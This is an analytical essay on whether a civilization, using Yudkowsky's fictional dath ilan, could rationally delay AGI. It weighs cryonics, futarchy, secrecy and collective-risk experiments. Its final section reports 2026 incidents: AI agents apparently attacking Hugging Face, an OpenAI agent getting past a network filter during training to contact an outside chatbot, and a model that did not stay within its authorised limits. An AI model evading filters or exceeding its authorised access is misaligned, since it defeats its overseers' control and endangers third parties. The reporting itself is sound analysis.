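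*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more. It also concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always make the world safer. Suppose somebody will build AGI as soon as the risk falls to 20 percent. A discovery that cuts the risk from 40 percent to 20 percent leads them to build sooner, and everyone else still faces a 20 percent risk.

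### Why dath ilan can afford to wait

For people who want those alive today to reach a very long future, the harm of waiting depends on how many of the living die in the meantime. The yearly chance of permanent death, m, replaces the hazard rate in the earlier rule for when to build. If P is the risk of disaster, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers P by more than m × (1 − P), which is roughly the yearly death rate when P is small. That rate is about 0.75 percent on Earth, so at a 10 percent risk of disaster, waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least 0.68 percentage points.

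Bostrom uses an annual death rate of 2.5 percent, because 40 years of remaining life corresponds to about one chance in 40 of dying each year. His figure is too high for the next few years but more realistic for a long wait, because the people alive today will be older by then.

Dath ilan permanently loses about 0.02 percent of its people each year if 3 percent of the preserved never return. If they all return, it loses only the hundred or so people a year who miss preservation. That is about one person in 10 million, based on the population of about a billion that Yudkowsky and Ravid give in *Dath Ilan*, a page on the LessWrong wiki. The true rate of loss from waiting is somewhere between these two, because the 3 percent includes disasters that would kill the living too.

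Suppose again that building AGI today would carry a 50 percent risk and that research halves it every 25 years. If nothing else goes wrong, the best waits are:

| Society | Yearly chance of permanent death | Best wait | Risk when AGI is built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 2 years | 47% |
| Earth, at the current rate | 0.75% | 31 years | 21% |
| Dath ilan, if 97% return | 0.02% | 149 years | 0.8% |
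| Dath ilan, if all return | 0.00001% | 427 years | 0.0004% |

A person with the same values and the same forecast would build AGI after 31 years if they lived on Earth, at a risk of about one in five, but would wait about 150 years if they lived in dath ilan.

These numbers assume that life after success is so long that the years before it hardly count, and that people don't mind spending a century in preservation. They also assume that research never slows down and restraint never fails. If there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that restraint fails and kills everyone, including the preserved, the best wait is 27 years on Earth and 89 in dath ilan. It would be 96 years in a world where nobody died permanently, so cryonics makes dath ilan's best wait almost as long as that world's.

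Cryonics also brings people's preferences closer together. Consider a woman so ill that she has a one in ten chance of dying this year. When the risk from AGI is already low, waiting another year on Earth benefits her only if it cuts that risk by nearly 10 percentage points. In dath ilan, where death probably means a long pause, a cut of 0.3 points is enough. But this depends on accepting the markets' estimate that preservation has a 97 percent chance of working. A dath ilani who thought the chance was only 50 percent would want AGI in 52 years, almost a century earlier than a neighbour who accepted the markets' estimate.

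Some of dath ilan's patience therefore comes from cryonics, and an equally well-governed world without cryonics would lack it. Good institutions do help to preserve nearly everyone. Dath ilan even has a government service, the Surreptitious Head Removers, that will preserve a murderer's victim and is sworn not to report the murderer. But no institution could make cryonics work if freezing destroyed what makes a person who they are, and on Earth even its supporters admit they have no strong evidence it will succeed. If cryonics didn't work in dath ilan, the Keepers would be asking millions of people a year to die for the sake of a safer AGI.

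Better medicine would have a similar effect. Bostrom considers a treatment that everyone expects to cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. People might then accept a 50-year wait for AGI, because their risk of dying during it would be about the same as their risk over less than 10 years now. But he doesn't think they would wait forever. Even if nobody died, they might still want AGI fairly soon if it would make life much better, they were impatient for that improvement, and research kept making AGI safer.

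### Against an indefinite pause

In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a broader case against long delays. He thought there was a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose open-ended restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. He expected even a short pause to grow longer. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI is safe, so a government that demanded proof might wait for centuries. People who feared for their jobs would want to keep the pause. If chips kept improving during the pause, lifting it would look more dangerous every year.

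Barnett doubted that a pause could last more than a few decades without something like a global police state. He also objected to *Astronomical Waste*, whose argument requires that a civilization twice as big is twice as good, that future people can replace present ones without loss, that a happy life counts as much in a million years as today, and that the future will be equally good however late it begins. Barnett found the last assumption especially weak. People who fear AGI often say that human values are fragile, so that a small error in copying them into a machine would ruin the future. If so, he argued, a million years of cultural and biological change could ruin it too.

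One answer is that people lose something when a machine replaces their values and don't when they change their own minds over many generations. But that depends on whether someone cares about people's current values or about their freedom to revise them, and a better forecast would not settle which to care about.

Much of Barnett's case doesn't apply to dath ilan. He thought AI would probably turn out well by default, but that is a disagreement about facts, and in the story the danger is real. He also gave a lot of weight to the people who would die during the wait, most of whom cryonics would save. His worry that a temporary pause might never end does apply. Some of his critics answered that regulators could exempt particular kinds of AI from a ban as experts found ways to make them safe.

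Bostrom describes how a pause could go on forever without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, they would rather wait a few more decades, and by then other people are in charge and feel the same. Competition would normally end this cycle, so he worries most about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. Dath ilan has only one government, so it has no competitor to end the wait.

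### Would never building it be a catastrophe?

Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and others go further. Philosophers who study existential risk usually count the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies early. On that definition, renouncing AGI forever would be an existential catastrophe if most of the good humanity could ever do depended on AGI. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom observes that they too seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with help from a team of genetically engineered geniuses.

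How bad it would be depends on how good life could be without AGI. Let v be the value of the best future without AGI, as a fraction of the value of a future with aligned AGI, and let p be the lowest risk that research can ever reach. Renouncing AGI forever is better if

v > 1 − p.

Bostrom's 97 percent limit comes from the same calculation, with v equal to 40/1,400. If research could reduce the risk to 1 percent, only someone who thought life without AGI could be more than 99 percent as good as life with it should give up AGI. That isn't an absurd opinion. Someone might value a world that humans understand and run themselves, and think even an obedient superintelligence would spoil it. For that person v is greater than 1, and no amount of safety research would justify building AGI.

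The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which people would first make themselves safe from extinction and then spend a very long time working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill has suggested that it might last a million years. The proposal is attractive because nobody would have to settle these disagreements now. But starting the reflection would already decide the matter against anyone who cares mainly about people now alive, since on Earth almost all of them would be dead within a century, while the preserved people of dath ilan could wait for the result.

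The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in 2021. He argued that ordinary people's choices often add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse, and that preventing all such changes would take a world government with power over much of everyday life. Such a government would also influence what people thought while they reflected, and its officials might never agree that it was time to end the reflection. Hanson's objection is strongest against a general freeze. A society that banned only AGI could leave most of life alone, but someone would still have to decide when the reflection was over. If Rawls was right that free people will keep disagreeing, even a million years of reflection might not bring them to agreement.

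### Keeping the rule without agreeing

A civilization could refrain from building AGI even if some of its members disagreed with the decision. People obey laws they voted against and pay taxes for wars they oppose, usually because they think the procedure was fair and expect to win some other time. Rawls hoped that people with very different philosophies could support the same basic institutions, each for their own reasons. A dissenter could think a ban on AGI was a mistake and still obey it, as long as the people who made it had listened to the objections and could repeal it.

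The two sides can also bargain, because those who want to hurry mostly want fewer people to die, while those who want to wait mostly want a lower risk from AGI. If Earth spent heavily on medicine and halved its death rate, somebody in the example above who wanted AGI in 31 years would be content to wait 52, which would allow 21 more years of research. Free cryonics for everyone is a similar bargain. Dath ilan already provides it, although its people don't know that it is in exchange for delaying AGI.

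Compensation is no use to people who will die before they receive it. A man with a year to live and no faith in cryonics gains nothing from a hospital that opens in ten years. He might accept the bargain for the sake of his children, who might benefit. If he doesn't, the law can still restrain him, but the ban could fail if even a few such people evaded it. Payment also won't satisfy someone who thinks the ban itself is an atrocity, just as it wouldn't have satisfied an abolitionist.

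People also have to believe that the other side will keep its promises. If the government says it will build AGI once the risk falls below 1 percent, someone has to measure the risk, and a later government has to honour a number it did not choose. Dissenters have less reason to wait if they suspect that government will lower the limit to 0.1 percent. Cautious people have the opposite fear, that an impatient generation will raise it.

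Dath ilan seems well prepared for ordinary political conflict. Its public holidays include the annual Oops It's Time To Overthrow the Government Festival, and the Keepers exist partly as a counterweight to the government. But the public can't object to a policy they have never heard of. The 324 Representatives consented to it, but only on trust. The researchers in the secret project know what everyone is waiting for and can judge whether the wait is still worthwhile, but a researcher who decides it isn't can't appeal to the public without revealing the secret.

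## Whether prediction markets and secrecy can support the decision

In dath ilan, the Keepers want the public to avoid certain policies but cannot say why, so they often make the point by betting. Prediction markets could in principle let people with secret knowledge influence a decision without explaining their reasons, and let everyone else check whether those people tend to be right, but both are harder for AGI than they sound.

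### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

Hanson's *Futarchy* proposes a form of government based on such bets. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, which might include health, leisure and the environment as well as income. Speculators would bet on how each proposed policy would affect this measure, and a proposal would become law whenever the prices clearly indicated that it would raise expected welfare.

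Hanson's main evidence is the record of betting markets. Racetrack odds are more accurate than racetrack experts' forecasts, and markets at Hewlett-Packard predicted printer sales better than the company's official forecasts. People who know little either stay out or lose their money. No country has tried futarchy, although the abstract of Hanson's Devcon talk, *Public epistemics and futarchy* (2024), mentions substantial trials in cryptocurrency projects.

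Most betting on Earth's prediction markets is about other things. Sports account for 81 percent of monthly volume on Kalshi, according to Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Monkey's Paw Curls* (2026). The written version, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, lists whether AI will be misaligned among the important questions that get less attention, many of which are far off, conditional or hard to settle.

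In dath ilan, traders forecast whether people will eventually vote that a policy was a bad idea. This vote takes the place of a welfare formula. When the Keepers bid against teaching children more computer science, Keltham guessed that the subject might damage some people's thinking in a way the Keepers would rather not describe.

Suppose two contracts each pay $1 if voters in 30 years call today's choice a mistake. The exchange refunds bets on the first contract if schools don't add the lessons, and bets on the second if they do. At first the contracts trade at 10 cents and 20 cents, so adding the lessons looks less likely to be judged a mistake. Then the Keepers buy the first contract until its price reaches 60 cents. The government drops the proposal, and the exchange refunds every bet on the first contract, including the Keepers' own.

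### Nobody collects on extinction

A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless because no one would be alive to collect. The price of the opposite contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives until a given date, is no better as a measure of extinction risk. A safe bond that pays $1 on the same date is also worth something only if people are alive to spend the money, so the two should cost the same whether traders put the risk of extinction at 1 percent or 50 percent.

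This flaw affects the 97 percent price on reviving dath ilan's preserved dead. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AGI kills everyone first, and a 97 percent chance of revival if it doesn't. The overall chance of revival is then 0.8 × 0.97, or about 78 percent. Traders who cared only about money would still pay 97 percent of the price of a bond, since both assets would be worthless if everyone died. The price can include that danger, as Keltham says it does, only if the Keepers bid what they believe even when another bid would earn more.

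Later votes have the same gap. Suppose the extra lessons carry a 5 percent chance of extinction. If people survive, there is a 10 percent chance that they vote the lessons a mistake. If schools do nothing, there is a 20 percent chance that people vote that a mistake. The contract will cost 10 cents for the lessons and 20 cents for doing nothing, so the government will adopt the lessons despite the risk of extinction.

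One way to bet on extinction is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017, Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Ignoring interest, those terms suit anyone who puts the risk above 50 percent. But doubling in 13 years is a real interest rate of about 5.5 percent a year, so someone who would otherwise borrow at that rate might accept without fearing AI. The lender also has to trust the borrower to have the money at the end, which is difficult over a century.

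Instead of betting on extinction, which would leave nobody alive to collect, traders could bet on related events, such as whether inspectors will find a secret AGI project within ten years. This is probably the best fix available, but somebody would still have to judge how much a secret project raises the risk of extinction, and no contract can reward them for getting that right.

### Prices and causes

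A conditional price can mislead even when everyone survives. It measures what traders expect to happen if the government adopts a policy, and that may be very different from what the policy causes.

Suppose the world is either safe, in which case welfare would be 100, or dangerous, in which case it would be 40. Traders think these are equally likely. A ban on faster chips would cost 2 points in a safe world and add 10 in a dangerous one, so on average it does 4 points of good. The government has evidence of its own, and adopts the ban 80 percent of the time if the world is dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it is safe. A ban is therefore bad news about the world. Expected welfare is

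0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 50 = 59.6

if the government adopts the ban, and

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88

if it doesn't. The prices make a helpful ban look as though it would cost 28.4 points.

The calculation uses a model from *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a critique whose main example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square. Traders might bid for the bull even though it would waste half a billion dollars, because a country that builds one is probably rich. They might bid against a useful bailout because bailouts come with crises. Restraint on AGI is more like the bailout, in that traders might bid against it even if it would help.

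*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by Dynomight, shows that the problem would remain even if prices alone made the decision. In its example, coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands on the same side, and there is a 59 percent chance that the side is heads. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the more expensive contract, pay that contract's holders $1 if the coin lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but a contract on coin B can be worth more, because if other traders discover that B always lands tails, they will bid the contract's price down and its buyers will get their money back.

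If traders are certain to learn the truth before the market closes, a buyer who pays x for coin B's contract gets back

0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × x,

which is more than x for any price below $1. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, revealing the truth about coin B 24 hours before closing, and until then traders bid B far above A. Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts would make traders always bid their true beliefs, as long as the exchange cancels bets when the price is too low.

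In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are biased, but attributes the bias to information that somebody learns after traders set the price and that then affects the decision. He proposes letting people with inside information trade and announcing the decision just before making it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organisers can hold a separate market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. This suits restraint well, since dath ilan's policy is already to wait. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he adds that the bias is rarely large enough to reverse the market's advice.

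*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* replies that traders can create the bias by themselves. If they all believe that only a frightened society bans chips, the market price conditional on a ban will reflect that fear, and any trader who ignores it will lose money. The evidence from real companies is limited. Ford once ran internal markets on whether customers would like a new car feature if the company tested it, and traders were much too optimistic about the less popular features. They may have reasoned that any feature Ford tested must have some merit. But Ford may have cancelled some of those markets instead of paying out, which would make the results hard to interpret.

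A stronger repair is to choose some policies by lottery. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* (EDT, or evidential decision theory, favours whichever action would be the best news) proposes cancelling 99.9 percent of markets and letting officials use their prices however they like. In the other 0.1 percent, a random draw chooses the policy and the bets are settled. Because a random choice gives no information about the state of the world, a policy's price has to reflect its effects.

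Critics doubted that traders would bother with bets that count one time in a thousand. The proposed solution was to make the stakes a thousand times larger. A sponsor who wanted to spend $10,000 attracting traders would offer $10 million, and an insurer could cover that for slightly more than $10,000. Manipulation is a harder problem. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* considers a company seeking a government contract when 1 percent of markets count and officials otherwise follow the highest price 80 percent of the time. The company could risk about 158 times the contract's value on pushing up its own price and still expect to profit. Defenders of the lottery reply that other traders would bet against the manipulator to make money, which is true if they have enough capital.

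With AGI, the lottery would sometimes select the disaster it was meant to help people avoid. Suppose there is one market a year on whether to build AGI or wait, a lottery decides one in a thousand of these markets, and each lottery is a coin flip. Over 200 years, there would be a 9.5 percent chance that at least one lottery came up "build". One commenter suggested giving terrible options less weight in the draw, but if building had zero weight, bets on it would never count.

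Hanson suggests a less drastic lottery, which would randomly reject 5 percent of the changes that the government would otherwise adopt. Because it only rejects changes, it would never force anyone to build AGI. It would improve estimates of what happens without a change. But Hanson acknowledges that estimates of what happens with a change could still be biased, and a society deciding whether to end its restraint needs those estimates most.

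### What the Keepers reveal by bidding

Most dath ilani have never heard of AGI, so if the Keepers didn't trade, prediction market prices on computing policy would leave out the greatest danger. Letting the Keepers trade corrects the prices, but a large unexplained bid also gives other traders a clue to the secret.

Suppose a student thinks there is a 2 percent chance that computing hides a terrible danger. The Keepers bid against 90 percent of policies that touch on a hidden danger and, for other reasons, against 5 percent of those that don't. After one bid against computer lessons, the student should raise the estimate to 27 percent. After a second, independent bid against faster chips, the student should raise it to 87 percent.

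The Keepers could make the pattern harder to detect by opposing more harmless policies. But to keep the first bid from raising the student's estimate above about 6 percent, they would have to bid against 30 percent of them. The Keepers would also be lying about what they expect, and their influence depends on people believing them.

Readers of the fiction argued about whether the result is still a market. One pointed out that most investors in the revival contract lack the relevant information, so if the Keepers can outbid everyone, the price is effectively a press statement. Another suggested that the Keepers must have an internal market, and someone replied that it would be weaker. A third reader worried that well-informed bets would leak the secret. The best reply was that stopping a dangerous policy matters more than protecting the secret, because the secret exists to stop such policies.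 The Keepers maintain their reputation so that people will believe an unexplained bid without asking too many questions.

The reader who called the Keepers' bid a press statement was mostly right. Someone who sells to the Keepers at 60 cents can expect a refund if the government drops the policy, and probably a loss if it goes ahead. Outsiders therefore have little reason to trade, and the price reflects the opinion of one well-informed group. A published number is still better than a vague warning, because people can compare it with what happens later. But when the Keepers' bid stops a policy, the exchange cancels the contract, so the Keepers lose no money even if they were wrong.

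Keltham says that if the Keepers were corrupt, they could be steering Civilization, because what they bid against largely doesn't get done. He adds that opposing computer lessons doesn't obviously fit any plan for world domination.

He could check their record on contracts that did pay out, but he would need a long one. Keepers who claimed 97 percent confidence and were right only 90 percent of the time would still have an 18 percent chance of getting at least 29 out of 30 predictions right. A good record on floods and harvests would also be weak evidence of their honesty on AGI, where they have the most to hide. The keepers could lodge a sealed explanation with every bid, and auditors could open it decades later. The auditors might expose past corruption, but they would have to learn about AGI and would then be insiders too.

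Futarchy's supporters on Earth have encountered a similar dependence on trust. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to raise a proposal's price without improving the proposal, and concludes that a robust market of this kind needs human reviewers. The Keepers are dath ilan's closest equivalent to such reviewers, and they also trade in the markets.

### How long a secret lasts

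Secrecy slows independent discovery. Most people never think of AGI, those who do have nobody to discuss it with, and the few who might want to build it have to start from nothing.

Brennan's fan fiction *dark ilan* is about the limits of secrecy. A government could remove clues such as self-driving cars and computer vision only by giving up the technology. Vellam, a former cheese inspector in the story, also notices academics who quietly disappeared and topics on which nobody has ever published a paper.

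The Keepers in the story swear never to lie, although they may mislead. When Vellam tells one of them his theory that there is a second conspiracy, she questions his assumptions and evidence but never says he is wrong, and he takes this as confirmation. Honest officials reveal information whenever they avoid a question, much as they do when they bid in a prediction market.

Vellam kept his discovery of AGI to himself for two years before reporting it. If a hundred people a year made the same discovery and each waited as long, about 200 people at any time would know about AGI without the Keepers knowing about them. The second conspiracy, in which the universe is already full of unaligned superintelligences and the Keepers use the AGI secret as a test of character, is a joke. But people who have uncovered one official deception do have reason to suspect another.

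Dath ilan's insiders may be a greater risk than people like Vellam. If the secret project employs a fifth of the smartest 1 percent of a billion people, it has 2 million insiders. For a 97 percent chance that none of them tells the public in 200 years, each insider's chance of telling must be no more than about 1 in 13 billion per year. Nobody is that reliable, so dath ilan must be counting on containing leaks, which is harder than preventing them if the leaker is one of the cleverest people alive.

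### What the secret costs

With 2 million people, the project has plenty of researchers to check one another's work, but the Keepers chose and briefed all of them, so it lacks independent critics. In *dark ilan*, the Keepers make Vellam a Keeper as soon as he sees through their deception, so the public loses an outsider who was good at finding the Keepers' mistakes.

If the narrator of the 2014 post guessed correctly, dath ilan partly solves this by publicising the theory of self-modifying agents without saying what it is for. Outsiders can then find errors in the mathematics, though they can't check whether it describes a machine they have never heard of.

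Secrecy also leaves the public unable to renew or withdraw the consent that the Representatives gave on its behalf. Contracts on later votes can substitute for that consent only if the Keepers eventually explain themselves, because the contracts are meant to forecast what people will think when they know more. If the Keepers never explain, people will vote on the computer lessons their children missed without knowing why they missed them.

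### Telling everyone

Under open restraint, the government would tell everyone why nobody may build AGI and keep only the dangerous technical details secret, as governments do with nuclear weapons. Experts could attack the reasoning, and voters could renew or repeal the policy. A chip supplier would know why a strange order was worth reporting. But more people would know that AGI was possible, and some would try to build it.

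Suppose a hundred people a year try to build AGI under open restraint and only one does under secrecy. Open restraint is equally safe if each attempt is a hundred times less likely to escape notice than under secrecy. An informed public would help the police a great deal, but perhaps not that much, so secrecy probably has the lower hazard rate while it lasts.

The trouble comes when it ends. Millions of people would hear about AGI at once, and would also hear that the officials they trusted most had deceived them about it. Let h₁ be the hazard rate while the secret holds, h₂ the hazard rate afterwards, and λ the yearly chance that the secret gets out. The chance that restraint lasts T years is

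S(T) = e^(−(h₁ + λ)T) + λ × (e^(−h₂T) − e^(−(h₁ + λ)T)) / (h₁ + λ − h₂).

The first term covers cases where the secret is still safe, and the second covers cases where it got out but restraint survived. The table assumes h₁ is 0.02 percent, h₂ is 0.5 percent, and open restraint has a constant hazard of 0.1 percent.

| Policy | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 200 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
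|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 98% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| Secret, 1% chance of exposure a year | 99% | 94% | 59% | 1% |
| Secret, 0.1% chance of exposure a year | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 38% |

If the chance of exposure is 1 percent each year, secrecy is slightly better for about 40 years and much worse after that. If the chance is 0.1 percent, secrecy is better for more than a thousand years. But with 2 million insiders, keeping the chance at 0.1 percent requires that each has only a 1 in 2 billion chance per year of exposing the secret, unless the Keepers can contain most leaks.

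Open restraint is therefore more likely to last for many generations, provided that most people who understand the danger don't want to build AGI and will help stop those who do. If an informed public were as hard to restrain as one that had just discovered a deception, the hazard under open restraint would also be 0.5 percent, and secrecy would be better over any period.

The highest Keeper's secrecy is easiest to defend as an emergency measure during the years it took to bring chips under control. After a few generations, the Keepers would probably do better to tell people themselves, at a time they choose, than to wait for someone like Vellam to do it.

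## Whether groups that see the danger hold back: experiments and AI developers

If the Keepers told everyone about AGI, they would be relying on people to avoid a shared danger that they understand. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people do this, using small groups, small sums of money and an imaginary climate disaster. In 2026, the people who run AI companies and governments faced a much more realistic version of the choice.

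### A danger everyone can see

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave €40 each to 30 groups of six students. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it didn't, they lost that money with a probability they had known from the start. Half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, one in ten when it was 50 percent, and none when it was 10 percent.

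Some of these failures were reasonable. A student who paid a fair share of €20 had €20 left. If nobody in the group paid, a student could expect to keep €36 at a 10 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €4 at 90 percent. Groups facing a 10 percent risk therefore had no financial reason to reach the target. But at 90 percent, every player knew that success was worth five times as much as paying nothing, and half the groups still fell short, most of them only slightly.

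Groups did better in a later experiment, reported in *Cooperative climate action under background risk* (Luo, de Boer and colleagues, 2025). In Bonn, 312 participants, mostly students, played a similar game and could not talk to each other. In the basic version, 15 of 17 groups reached the target. One difference is that groups that missed the target lost 90 percent of their savings for certain, so nobody could hope to be lucky. The joint account also paid for real carbon permits, which may have made people more generous. In two other versions, the researchers added a 20 percent chance of losing everything whatever the group did, to imitate wars and economic crises, and about nine in ten groups still succeeded.

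Talking helps too. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe an experiment in which software made three players pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing, which left those three richer. When players couldn't communicate, the richer ones kept paying much less than the others. When everyone could announce what they intended to pay, the richer players offered to make up the difference, and far more groups succeeded. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication had no effect on committed free riders but made cooperative players more willing to keep paying when the group was behind.

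In these games, cooperative players can make up for a free rider. Five players who pay €24 each reach €120 without the sixth. But if one of six companies builds AGI, the other five can't undo that by refraining. The success rates in the games therefore probably overstate the chance that AI developers would all hold back, even before allowing for the uncertainty about where the danger begins.

### When nobody knows where the line is

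In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that fear of a known threshold made cooperation "virtually assured". People also cooperated when they didn't know how bad the disaster would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range in which the threshold might lie to find out how much uncertainty people could cope with. Ten players each had €20 in savings and €11 to spend on poker chips, ten of which cost €0.10 each and ten €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, everyone lost €15. Players could first propose a target and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding.

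If the threshold is 150, the group can reach it by having everyone buy ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. Anyone who then skips an expensive chip saves €0.95 and loses €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more expensive chip lowers the chance of disaster by only about 1 percentage point. The chip costs the buyer €1 and brings back about €0.20, of which €0.15 comes from the lower risk and €0.05 is what the chip pays. The ten players together gain about €2 from it, so they would all be better off if everyone bought more, but each does better by not buying. The uncertainty therefore makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, whereas with a known threshold it was a stag hunt.

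The same calculation for each version of the game predicts the results fairly well:

| Where the threshold could be | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it is the last one needed | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.41 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.76 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.53 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

No group succeeded unless an expensive chip could be worth more than it cost. Even with a range of 145 to 155, most groups failed, because an expensive chip is worth more than it costs only if the others buy enough to bring the total into the range.

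AI developers face a similar problem, since nobody knows how capable an AI has to be before people lose control of it. Imagine ten developers who all believe that one of the next 100 steps in capability will be fatal to everyone, with each step equally likely to be the fatal one. The developer who takes a step gains 2 percent of what that developer would lose in a disaster. The first step carries a 1 percent risk, so it looks worthwhile. The risk of the next step reaches 2 percent only when 50 steps remain, but the first 50 steps together carry a 50 percent chance of disaster. If the developers had counted each other's losses, the expected loss from the first step would have been 10 percent of one developer's loss, against a gain of 2 percent, and nobody would have taken it. They would also all have wanted to stop at step 59 if they had known that step 60 was fatal.

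People are somewhat more cooperative than this arithmetic implies. Hurlstone and his colleagues tested 240 people at an Australian university over ten rounds, using the same amounts as the 2008 game but in dollars. Groups that knew the target was $120 had a 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss. When the target could be anywhere from $0 to $240, the chance fell to 42 percent. These groups still paid about $101 on average, although self-interest alone would have justified only about $11. Players could see what everyone had paid after each round, which may be why uncertainty did less damage than in the single-round game.

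Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84 to $156 did not help. Narrowing it to $108 to $132 raised the chance of avoiding the loss to 61 percent, but with only ten groups in each version, the increase could have been luck. A total of $22 from each player would have made the group completely safe, but only two of the ten groups paid that much. The less people knew about the target, the further their payments fell short of their pledges.

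An AI accident is a less useful warning than the ones in this experiment, because it can show that a company's safeguards are poor but not how many more steps are safe. Somebody would have to pay for research to find that out. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) lists AI among the problems of this kind and models people who can pay to learn a hidden threshold. In the model, information helps groups succeed when it is cheap but makes them do worse when it is expensive, and a person should never pay more for it than the cost of cooperating. If buyers share what they learn, groups begin to cooperate at lower levels of risk. False information does more damage when it comes from people with many connections. The study had no human subjects, but this last result suggests a risk for dath ilan, where the Keepers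 do the research and everyone else trusts them.

The experiments have other limits. Players in Bonn earned an average of €4.33, and people might be much more careful if failure meant death, or more reckless if winning meant a fortune. In these games, nobody gains from the disaster itself, whereas whoever builds AGI first may expect to become very rich or powerful. The players also believed in the danger because the experimenter had told them the rules, so the games leave out people who think the danger is imaginary. Some versions last longer, such as the game in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, which had one round a day for 28 days, but dath ilan's leaders have to hold back for generations.

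The researcher Anna Dreber suggested in an IPS news report on the 2008 experiment that groups that failed might learn to do better if they played again. No one could try again after a fatal AGI.

### Acting out the race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about competition over AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, each lasting about four and a half hours. Players usually formed four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chose two policies and divided up its research effort without knowing what the others had chosen. If a team built the most advanced kind of AI in the game, a dice roll helped decide whether it was safe.

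Many of the players knew the subject well. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Other games were run for insurance companies, university courses and student groups. Five games took place at conferences of effective altruists, who tend to be particularly worried about AI.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report frequencies in words instead of percentages. When teams made their research public, the companies almost always began to race. Teams deceived each other in most games. In one example, the team playing Microsoft signed a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research was complete, then kept advancing it in secret. Last-minute negotiations prompted by a race usually failed, and the deals that players did reach often broke down in cyberattacks or war. Good outcomes almost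 always required cooperation, which usually happened only when a government took control of its companies or formed a partnership with them.

These results don't give odds for the real world. The game's designers made companies race ahead unless the governments acted, and they built in a series of discoveries leading to very advanced AI. Three of those designers also ran the games, judged the players' moves and helped write the paper. They had filled in a record of events for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came through word of mouth. Players were also acting as leaders, so someone who might have stopped in real life could have raced because it seemed to fit the role.

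The facilitators thought players were most likely to succeed if they recognised the danger early, built trust over years and agreed on a treaty with thorough verification. Players can't build that kind of trust in an afternoon's game. The facilitators also came to believe that an agreement had to guarantee the independence of both democratic and undemocratic governments, so that neither had to fear conquest. Even when players reached a treaty and kept to it, they usually still had to roll the dice to find out whether the AI was safe.

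### Pauses, offers and agreements in 2026

AI companies paused several times in 2026, mostly because something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, found that a group of its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

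On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. That month, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

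Giving up weeks of training and a new product is a real sacrifice, but these pauses dealt with faults in particular systems and did not stop the companies from developing AI. OpenAI had started to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with limits on who could use its full abilities, two days after naming it the first of its models to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI still planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

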